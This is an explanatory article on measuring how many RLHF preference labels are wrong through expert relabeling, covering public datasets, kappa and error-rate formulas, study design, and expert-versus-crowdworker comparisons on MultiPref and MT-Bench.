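# Expert Relabeling of RLHF Preference Data: How Many Labels Are Wrong, and in Which Direction

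## Preference labels and what it means for one to be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores behavior, and nobody knows how to write such a rule for a task like "answer this question well". RLHF instead learns the scoring from examples of human choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces its modern form to work published in 2011. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) calls learning from human preferences the standard method for adapting language models to conversation with users.

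A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a human rater marked as better. Expert relabeling means having a better informed or more careful person judge the same two answers, then comparing the two verdicts. Few studies have used screened experts for this. Many published error rates rest on the judgment of the researchers who ran the study, or of another model.

### One pair, from prompt to chat model

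In an invented example, a parent writes to a chatbot, "My eight-month-old has a cough. Is there something natural I can give her? Keep it short." Answer A is two sentences long and suggests a little honey in warm water. Answer B is 200 words long. It recommends fluids and saline drops, lists the signs that call for a doctor, and warns against honey before the first birthday because of infant botulism, a rare but dangerous poisoning. A rater picks A. The dataset now stores the prompt with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. This record is a preference pair, and the rater's choice is its original label.

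The classic account of what happens next is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, for a training set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs. One misplaced answer can therefore make several pairs wrong. For example, a contractor who ranks the best of nine answers last gets eight pairs wrong.

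The pairs go into a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers A to B to the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all pairs.

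Suppose the reward model already scores the careful answer B two points above A. A label for B would barely change the model, because the scores already agree with it. The actual label, for A, pushes the gap between the scores in the other direction, about seven times as strongly. One such pair among tens of thousands has little effect, but the effect can be large if many pairs contain the same mistake.

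A reward model of this kind learns to predict raters' preferences, so its predictions can be accurate even when the raters are mistaken. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted chance of a preference matched how often crowdworkers expressed it. A plain label also doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues' interface let crowdworkers indicate this, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. With equal weights, the mistake of choosing a clumsy phrase over a neat one counts as much as the mistake of choosing an answer that recommends honey for a baby.

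In the last stage, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model toward answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person labels anything at this stage, so the raters' mistakes reach the chat model through the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues note a revival of methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences. In these methods too, the labels determine which answer becomes more likely.

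### The public datasets

Companies publish little of the preference data behind their products, so relabeling studies mostly use a handful of public datasets. What counts as an original label is rather different in each dataset.

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset for helpful and harmless behavior. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness from crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork. The workers chatted with a model and picked one of two answers at each turn. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful answer, so the other answer became the chosen one for training. The version later researchers use has 161,000 training and 8,550 test examples, according to *Pref-CTRL* (2026).

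The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset come from Reddit votes rather than annotators. The dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments on posts from 18 forums. A later comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, because the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. According to Stanford's description of the dataset (2023), the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and visible scores influence later voters.

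NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets contain ratings, so a researcher who wants preference pairs has to derive them by comparing scores. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 US annotators, who scored 37,120 answers one at a time on helpfulness and four other attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 US annotators, who scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three people scoring each answer. While cleaning HelpSteer2, the vendor and the researchers threw out roughly half of all annotations before release.

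*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 instead of human raters. The dataset has four answers to each of 63,967 instructions, drawn from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers. The common pairwise version has 64,000 pairs, according to *Data Checklist* (2024). In each pair, the chosen answer is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025). A wrong label here is either a mistake by GPT-4 or an artifact of how its scores were turned into pairs.

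The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, from Peking University, combines human and AI raters. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 166,800 preference labels from over 28 annotators working jointly with an AI system. Part of the data has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so an answer can be preferred for one and rejected for the other. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports 83,400 entries and identifies the AI system as GPT-4.

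MultiPref is the dataset closest to expert relabeling, since it has expert and ordinary labels for the same pairs. It contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, and the whole pool numbered 227 people, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

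In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the rater is also the user. PRISM participants held conversations about values and controversial topics and judged answers from 21 models, according to *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, vote between models' answers to their own prompts. Jha points out that PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so the data contains no second opinion on any label.

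### Four ways to be wrong

People who call a preference label wrong can mean at least four things by it.

The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip, which the rater would correct on a second look. For example, the rater may have clicked the wrong button or mixed up which answer was on the left.

A label can also be wrong because the rater missed a fact. The rater chose deliberately, but relied on a false belief or overlooked an error in one of the answers, and would switch on learning the truth. This can easily happen in crowdsourced data. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Zhang and colleagues also note that errors in answers can be hard for annotators to detect.

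A label can also be wrong because it breaches the written instructions, though datasets vary widely in how much instruction annotators received. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues defined every rating level for annotators and put them through a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample answers. Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so a reviewer of HH-RLHF has few rules to check a label against. Instructions can also change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice between the same two answers could therefore follow the instructions at one stage and breach them at the other.

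Finally, a label can be wrong because it is a choice an expert would not make. Expert relabeling measures this directly by checking the original label against the expert's, which serves as the reference label.

The parent's question about the cough shows how these come apart. Suppose the written instructions include the rule that a long answer loses whenever the user asked for a short one. By that rule A should win. A pediatrician, asked which answer is better for the parent, picks B. Now let four raters label the pair:

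| Rater | Recorded choice | Slip? | Missed fact? | Breach of instructions? | Differs from the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know that honey is dangerous for babies; likes the short answer | A | no | yes | no | yes |
| Knows about the honey; applies the length rule anyway | A | no | no | no | yes |
| Knows about the honey; ignores the length rule | B | no | no | yes | no |
| Knows about the honey; means to pick B and clicks A | A | yes | no | no | yes |

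Three of the four labels are wrong by the pediatrician's standard. Only one is wrong by the written rule, and it is the one label the pediatrician agrees with. The error rate for the same four labels is therefore 75% or 25%, depending on which standard defines an error. The dataset doesn't help resolve this, because it contains "A chosen" three times for three unrelated reasons.

The second rater understood the question, knew the facts and followed the rule she was given. Experts relabeling the data would count her label as an error, and for the purpose of training a safe chat model it probably is one. But the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule, so retraining her or replacing her with a more careful rater would not fix the label.

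Not every sense of "wrong" fits every dataset. A Reddit label in the Stanford data sums up many votes, so no single rater could retract it, and the voters had no labeling instructions to violate. In Chatbot Arena, an expert has less authority than it seems, because the voter wrote the prompt and knows what he wanted from it, while the expert knows the subject but has to guess the intention. InstructGPT's contractors had the same problem with prompts other people wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

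Two careful, informed people may also disagree about a pair because they want different things, such as more detail or less. When Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2, they allowed for moderate differences between annotators because these can come from individual preference as well as from misunderstanding the task. A difference of taste is not an error in any of the four senses, although a single expert's relabeling can easily make it look like one.

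### Bad pairs

Some pairs have defects that relabeling cannot fix. If answer B in the example instead recommended a spoonful of adult cough syrup, the pediatrician would reject both answers. A rater forced to choose could defend either one, so the label would not be wrong in any useful sense.

HH-RLHF has many of these, partly by design. Workers collecting its harmlessness data continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, so the model's next two answers tended to follow a more harmful exchange. Bai and colleagues themselves thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a sample of the chosen conversations by hand and judged that in about 43% of them the annotator could only choose between a harmful answer and a less harmful one.

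A preference label doesn't show whether both answers in a pair are bad. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged, and a pair of terrible answers can produce the same training signal as a pair of excellent ones. The label on a bad pair can also be wrong. If one answer is mildly rude and the other gives working instructions for a burglary, a harmlessness label that favors the instructions is a mistake. But correcting it only teaches the reward model that the rude answer is less harmful. Teaching it what a good answer looks like requires a new answer. A study that counts every bad pair as a labeling error will overstate how often raters chose wrongly.

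The remaining questions are how many of the original labels in these datasets are wrong, by a standard stated in advance, and whether the errors favor one kind of answer. Random errors mostly add noise to the reward model's scores. But if raters keep preferring the short, confident answer about honey, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the chat model then learns to write them.

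## How an error rate is calculated from repeated labels

A researcher estimating how many labels in a dataset are wrong has no answer key, so she can only have people judge the same pairs again and count how often the verdicts match. Turning that count into an error rate takes a little algebra and an assumption about how raters make mistakes, and most of the problems come from the assumption.

### Agreement and kappa

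Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice, and the disagreement rate is the remainder. In an invented example, a crowdworker and an expert judge the same 100 pairs, and both may call a tie:

| | Expert: first answer | Expert: second answer | Expert: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker: first answer | 40 | 8 | 7 | 55 |
| Crowdworker: second answer | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
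| Crowdworker: tie | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 54 | 30 | 16 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 20 + 4 = 64 pairs. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them had read the answers. The crowdworker picks the first answer 55% of the time and the expert 54%, so two people choosing blindly at those rates would both land on it in 0.55 × 0.54 = 29.7% of pairs. Adding the same products for the second answer and for ties gives a chance agreement of 41.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

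$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.64 - 0.418}{1 - 0.418} \approx 0.38$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fleiss's kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. Three unanimous raters score 1, and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average of these scores replaces P_o. The researcher calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled choices instead of from each rater's choices separately. In the table above, pooling barely changes the result, and Fleiss's kappa is also 0.38.

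How ties are handled affects the result much more than the choice of kappa. If the researcher drops every pair on which either person called a tie, 78 of the 100 pairs remain, agreement rises from 64% to 77%, and both kappas rise to 0.51. If she instead keeps all the pairs and gives half credit when only one person calls a tie, agreement is 73%. Dropping ties tends to remove the closest calls, so the 77% measures agreement on an easier set of pairs. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, reports tie rates from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

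Percent agreement can seem acceptable even when kappa is close to zero. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had three crowdworkers judge whether each of 400 texts was factually consistent with a source. They agreed 60.5% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.07. Because the crowdworkers called most of the texts consistent, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance alone, as calculated from those two figures.

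To calculate kappa for preference data, a researcher has to code each verdict by the position of the preferred answer, with the two answers in random order. Each position then holds the preferred answer about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa for two options is about 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. If she codes the verdicts as "chosen" and "rejected" instead, the original label is "chosen" for every pair. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is zero however good the labels are.

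### From agreement to error

Suppose every pair has a right answer, two raters each get it wrong with the same probability e, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. With two options and no ties, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 77% implies that each rater is wrong about 13% of the time, and 63% implies about 24.5%. The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because either rater may be the one at fault. (The equation has a second solution, in which both raters are wrong most of the time. Researchers assume that their raters do better than a coin.)

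In expert relabeling, the two raters are not supposed to be equally good. Let e_c be the crowdworker's error rate, e_x the expert's, and d the disagreement rate. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so d = e_c(1 − e_x) + e_x(1 − e_c), which gives:

$$e_c = \frac{d - e_x}{1 - 2e_x}$$

Say the expert disagrees with 30% of the original labels. If the expert never errs, 30% of the labels are wrong. If the expert errs 10% of the time, 25% are wrong, and if the expert errs 20% of the time, about 17% are. Reporting the raw 30% as an error rate therefore assumes a perfect expert. One way to estimate the expert's error rate, e_x, is to have two experts judge the same pairs. If they agree on 82% of them, the formula for equally good raters gives an error rate of 10% each.

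With three raters, nobody has to assume that any two are equally good. For raters i and j with independent mistakes:

$$(1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j) = 2A_{ij} - 1$$

Three raters form three pairings, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose an expert agrees with one crowdworker on 81.5% of pairs and with another on 72.5%, while the crowdworkers agree with each other on 67.5%. The right-hand side of each equation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying the two values that involve the expert and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e_x)² = 0.81, so the expert's error rate, e_x, is 5%. The crowdworkers' error rates are 15% and 25%, respectively.

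This is the simplest case of the Dawid-Skene model, a standard statistical method for combining labels from raters of unknown accuracy. The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible right answer, and it works even if different raters label different items. The usual way to fit it is to estimate the right answers from the raters' current error rates, re-estimate the error rates from those answers, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

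*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes a closely related solution for automatic classifiers because the algebra can produce an irrational square root, while the error rate on any actual set of items is one whole number divided by another. The objection is fair if the answer is treated as the exact error rate on those items. The answer can still serve as an estimate, provided the raters' mistakes are close to independent.

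### Mistakes that raters share

Raters' errors are often not independent. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a dataset contain a trap, such as a confident false statement, that fools every rater. On the other 90%, each rater errs independently 10% of the time. The true error rate is 10% + 9% = 19%. But the raters always agree on the trap pairs, which brings their total agreement to about 84%. From that agreement, the formula for equally good raters gives an error rate of 9%, less than half the true rate. Adding a third rater who falls for the same trap doesn't help, since the three-rater solution also gives 9%. Comparing the raters with an expert also misses the shared errors if the expert falls for the trap.

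In Nahum and colleagues' study, 37.9% of the texts that all three crowdworkers called consistent were inconsistent according to both the original label and the researchers' final label.

Raters' mistakes tend to coincide when some pairs are harder than others, even if the raters share no misconception. If raters err 2% of the time on the easy half of a dataset and 40% on the hard half, with independent mistakes within each half, their average error rate is 21%. Two raters would agree on 74% of pairs, and applying the formula to that agreement rate gives an estimated error rate of only 15%.

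*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that agreement still limits how accurate raters can be in this situation, provided that one rater being right makes it no less likely that another is. For two equally accurate raters, the chance that both are right is then at least the square of their accuracy. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate A is at least that square, and their accuracy is at most √A. With 77% agreement, accuracy is at most 88%, so the error rate is at least 12%. The formula for independent mistakes gave 13%, which is close to this minimum.

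High agreement between AI raters can also make their error rate look lower than it is. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automatic method for generating preference data, reports that language-model annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators reached nearly 80%. If the models' mistakes were independent, 90% agreement would imply an error rate of about 5%. But models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes, which would make the true rate higher.

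Close calls have the opposite effect and lower agreement without anyone being careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and p_e the chance that the expert does. The expected agreement on that pair is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

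If both chances are 60% and the annotator is always careful (η = 1), the two people agree only 52% of the time. The formula for equally good raters turns this into an error rate of 40%, even though both did their job properly. The formulas in this section assume that each pair has a right answer and count every choice of the less popular answer as a mistake.

### Agreement in the founding papers

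The early papers on RLHF for language models all reported agreement figures, and later work often quotes them as if they were comparable. The figures are for models from 2019 to 2022, and most do not involve independent experts.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers from Scale AI pick the best of four texts, so random choices would match 25% of the time. According to the main text, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the labelers 38% of the time on which story continuation was most cheerful, and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat these figures in their survey. But the 2019 paper's appendix gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between labelers on the same two tasks, and 44% and 38% as the agreement between a researcher and a labeler. The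 appendix is probably more reliable, because it lists every pairing with its margin of error and describes the sample of 100 queries, each answered by five labelers and two researchers.

If the appendix is right, the labelers agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers (46 ± 2% against 38 ± 5%). Shared mistakes would produce this pattern. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers mainly checked whether a summary copied its source, which is quick to do. Consistent with that, the labelers strongly preferred the first three sentences of a source to human-written summaries.

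Later papers mostly used two-way comparisons, which makes conversion easier. The main figures come from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, from Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT, and from Bai and colleagues on the data behind HH-RLHF:

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Error rate if both were equally good and made independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
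| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | 16% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77 ± 2% | 13% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers of the training data with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of labelers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 13% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 24.5% |

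The two figures from Stiennon and colleagues imply that the labelers erred less often than the researchers who trained them. If the researchers erred 16% of the time, the correction for an imperfect expert puts the labelers' error rate at only 10%. Either the labelers were unusually accurate or the figures are too imprecise for this calculation. The margin of error can account for the gap, since the two groups would have equal error rates if the true agreement rate between researchers were 77%. Selection also plays a part, because Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough in training. They also left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

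The same paper allows a rough check on whether mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeler. If labelers and researchers all made independent mistakes at the rate implied by 72% agreement, the vote would have reached about 78%, so the labelers probably didn't all make the same mistakes. But the check can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share. Agreement between labelers and researchers also varied with difficulty, ranging from about 65% to 85% depending on the labeler and the comparison.

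Ouyang and colleagues' second group of labelers had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more than the screened group did. This doesn't mean they were better labelers, because they may have judged easier comparisons or shared more habits, and neither group's agreement rate measures how well its labels match an expert's.

Bai and colleagues described their 63% agreement as poor compared with the earlier papers. They had picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without filtering on the quality of their labels. They measured agreement on about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The crowdworker error rate implied by 63% agreement depends heavily on how often the researchers erred. If the researchers erred as often as the crowdworkers,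 about 24.5% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. The crowdworkers' error rate rises to 31% if the researchers erred 16% of the time, and to 37% if they never erred.

For comparison, *TaP* reports that human agreement in earlier work was usually 60% to 75%, and that its own was nearly 80% after excluding some samples.

### What a sound relabeling study looks like

A study measuring an error rate can avoid several of these problems by design. It starts with a random sample, because any other sample describes only the pairs that someone found interesting. The experts should not see the original labels, which could sway them, and each pair's answers should appear in random order so that their position doesn't hint at the original label. The experts also need a written standard before they start, for the reasons discussed in the honey example.

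The experts should be able to mark a pair as a tie. If 20% of the pairs are true ties and the study forces a choice, the expert will contradict the original label on about half of them. That adds about 10 percentage points to the apparent error rate, even though the original rater made no mistake on those pairs. The experts should also have a "both bad" option, so that the study can count bad pairs separately from true ties.

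At least two experts should judge every pair, first alone and then together. Nahum and colleagues did this with labels for factual consistency rather than preference, and their experts were two of the paper's own authors. The two labeled 222 examples independently, in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels or those from language models. They agreed on 75.7%, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49. After they discussed the examples on which they differed, agreement rose to 93.2% and kappa to 0.85. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers similarly reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they discussed.

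In 69.3% of the changes made during discussion, a label moved from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one expert had found a fault that the other had missed. A single expert would have missed many of these faults, leaving errors in the reference labels. The formulas should use only the first-round agreement, because labels that two experts have settled together are no longer independent. That agreement implies that each expert was wrong about 14% of the time on these examples. The examples were harder than average because the experts saw only cases where the language models had contradicted the original label.

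Nahum and colleagues assumed that an original label was right whenever the models agreed with it. This saved work, but any mistake that the models shared with the original raters stayed in the data, so the error rates of 6% to 21% across four datasets are more likely to be too low than too high.

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no expert, in which the same person labels some pairs twice. A careful annotator should mostly repeat her choice, while someone who guesses will match herself only half the time. The method works well when annotators differ in taste, but it can't detect a false belief, because an annotator who doesn't know that honey is dangerous for babies will twice choose the response that recommends it.

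### How many pairs to check

For a random sample of n pairs, of which a share p turn out to be wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n):

| Pairs checked | Margin if 20% are wrong | Margin if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ± 12.4 points | ± 15.5 points |
| 400 | ± 3.9 points | ± 4.9 points |
| 4,000 | ± 1.2 points | ± 1.5 points |

Relabeling ten times as many pairs shrinks the margin of error by a factor of only about three. Forty pairs can be enough to detect a serious problem in a dataset, but too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Four hundred are enough for most purposes, and 4,000 are mainly useful for comparing subgroups or testing whether errors favor one kind of answer.

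The simple formula is unreliable for small samples and rare errors, so Nahum and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method. For 8 wrong labels out of 40, it gives a range of about 9% to 36%. In their worst dataset, 21.2% of 160 sampled labels were wrong, and they estimated a lower limit of 15.8% for the full dataset.

These margins cover only random sampling error, and other factors can widen them. Correcting for an expert who errs 10% of the time divides the margin by 0.8, which widens it from ± 3.9 points to ± 4.9. Pairs from the same source also carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. Bai and colleagues' conversations typically contain about four comparisons each, and one InstructGPT ranking can yield 36 pairs. Careful researchers account for this by sampling one pair from each conversation or ranking, or by calculating the margin from whole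 conversations.

Judging individual annotators takes far more checking than judging a dataset. Liu and colleagues estimated that on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell diligent annotators from careless ones, because so many of the pairs are close calls. They point out that a company able to pay for this could have the experts do the labeling instead.

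### Samples of suspect labels

Since expert time is expensive, researchers often use a model to flag suspicious labels and send mostly those to the experts. This finds more errors per hour, but the share of errors among the checked labels is no longer the error rate of the dataset. The remedy is to check some unflagged labels as well and weight each group by its share of the dataset:

$$e = w_{\text{flagged}}\, e_{\text{flagged}} + w_{\text{unflagged}}\, e_{\text{unflagged}}$$

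Suppose a model flags 10,000 of 100,000 labels. Experts check 200 flagged labels at random and find 120 wrong (60%), then check 200 unflagged labels at random and find 20 wrong (10%). Weighting each rate by its group's share of the dataset gives an estimated error rate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%, with a margin of about ±3.8 points. Pooling the two samples would give 140 out of 400, or 35%, which is too high because flagged labels make up half of the labels checked but only a tenth of the dataset.

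Nearly all of that margin comes from the unflagged labels, because they make up 90% of the dataset. Checking 50 flagged and 350 unflagged labels would cut the margin to about ± 3.1 points for the same amount of work, though the experts would find fewer errors to correct. If they check only flagged labels, they can't estimate the dataset's error rate, however they weight the results. In this example, they would learn that at least 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong but miss the 9% that are wrong and that the model failed to flag.

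## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same comparisons

Most preference datasets can't be used to compare experts with crowdworkers, because that requires several labels for the same pair and a record of who gave each one. Jha points out, for example, that NVIDIA released HelpSteer2 with only combined scores and no annotator identities. MultiPref, however, includes every rater's label. Smaller checks cover Chatbot Arena, its offshoot for questions about images, and a question set called MT-Bench.

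### MultiPref's two groups

Miranda, Wang and colleagues built the MultiPref dataset for *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), a paper on which comparisons to give to people and which to an AI. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts with relevant graduate degrees judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank*, the raters also marked each preference as clear or slight, chose separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave their reasons.

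An expert's degree matters most for prompts that call for specialist knowledge. A chemist can catch a false statement about solvents that a layperson would miss, but has no special authority to judge which of two birthday poems is better.

Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group do not vary, and left the question to later work. Jha examined it in August 2026 and found that the two experts agreed on 49.9% of all pairs. This is somewhat better than chance, because raters could also call a tie. *ResponseRank* reports that 26% of pairs were ties, and Jha reports that answer B won 1.78 times as often as answer A. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 36% of pairs, so the experts' kappa was only about 0.2.

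The crowdworkers were probably not much more consistent than the experts. Both groups were unanimous on 2,885 pairs, or 27.6% of the dataset. This implies that the crowdworkers were unanimous on at most about 55% of all pairs, unless they were less likely to agree with each other on the pairs where the experts were unanimous.

### How often the groups reverse each other

When two raters in a group disagree, the group has no majority, so the researcher needs a rule for assigning it a verdict. Jha tried four rules on the full dataset and also did a count using only the pairs on which neither group split. In the table, a label counts as different whenever the groups' verdicts differ, and a winner counts as reversed when the groups pick opposite answers.

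| What happens when a group splits | Pairs | Label differs | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair is left out | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| The group's label becomes a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| A beats B, and B beats a tie | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| B beats a tie, and a tie beats A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A beats a tie, and a tie beats B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The 29.8% results mostly from how its rule handles splits. If one expert picks A while the other expert and both crowdworkers pick B, the rule turns the experts' label into A and counts a reversal, even though three of the four raters chose B. The 2.5% errs in the opposite direction because it treats every split as a tie, so a pair can count as a reversal only if both groups are unanimous. About 265 pairs do, the same ones that produce the 9.2%, but here they are divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885.

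Jha prefers the 9.2% figure, which needs no rule for split votes, but calls it a floor because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. Requiring unanimity also hides individual mistakes. Suppose all four raters err independently on 18% of pairs and never call a tie. Two raters who agree would both be wrong only about 5% of the time, so when both groups are unanimous, they would reverse each other on about 9% of pairs, while a single expert and a single crowdworker would disagree on about 30%.

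Jha found that the groups' labels differed about equally often whether the two models being compared were close in overall quality or far apart (between 48% and 51% in each third of the data). This seems to conflict with the idea that the unanimous pairs are easier. But the gap between two models' average quality is a poor guide to how close two particular answers are, since a strong model can give a bad answer and a weak model a good one.

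These figures don't measure how often crowdworkers were wrong, because nobody established which group was right on the 265 reversed pairs. In the other 14.4% of unanimous pairs with different labels, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner, which may reflect only different thresholds for calling a tie.

### MT-Bench, where both groups were well educated

Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). This time he compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from 58 recruited "experts", mostly graduate students, whom the authors considered more skilled than average crowdworkers. Both groups had judged 292 of the same comparisons, and neither group was split on 246 of them. The two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of those 246. They picked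 opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21 comparisons, with a margin of error of roughly ±3.5 percentage points.

MT-Bench's 8.5% probably reflects better agreement than MultiPref's 9.2%, even though the two figures are almost identical. MT-Bench's 3,355 votes are spread over as many as 2,400 combinations of question, turn and model pair, so many of its "groups" were probably one person, whose vote automatically counts as unanimous. The 8.5% is therefore closer to a disagreement rate between individuals.

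Zheng and colleagues' figures for individual votes on the first turn support this. With ties included, authors and experts agreed 65% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 63%. Without ties, the figures were 83% and 81%. If their mistakes were independent, the figures without ties imply error rates of about 11% for the experts and 8% for the authors.

Three features of the study could have raised agreement. Raters were told to use the tie button sparingly, and they saw reference solutions for some math and reasoning questions. When their vote differed from GPT-4's, they also saw GPT-4's reasoning and could ask to change their vote. They were willing to change it in 34% of these cases, so some of the human labels may partly reflect GPT-4's judgment.

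### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models twice, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were on MT-Bench. On MultiPref, they matched under every rule in the table except the last, where four of the six models changed rank. Jha attributes that exception to the surplus of B labels.

Experts and crowdworkers rank the models in the same order because most of their disagreements cancel out in the averages. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbors in the ranking swap places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them, and that difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbors on MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points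 apart had a 38% chance of swapping but kept their order.

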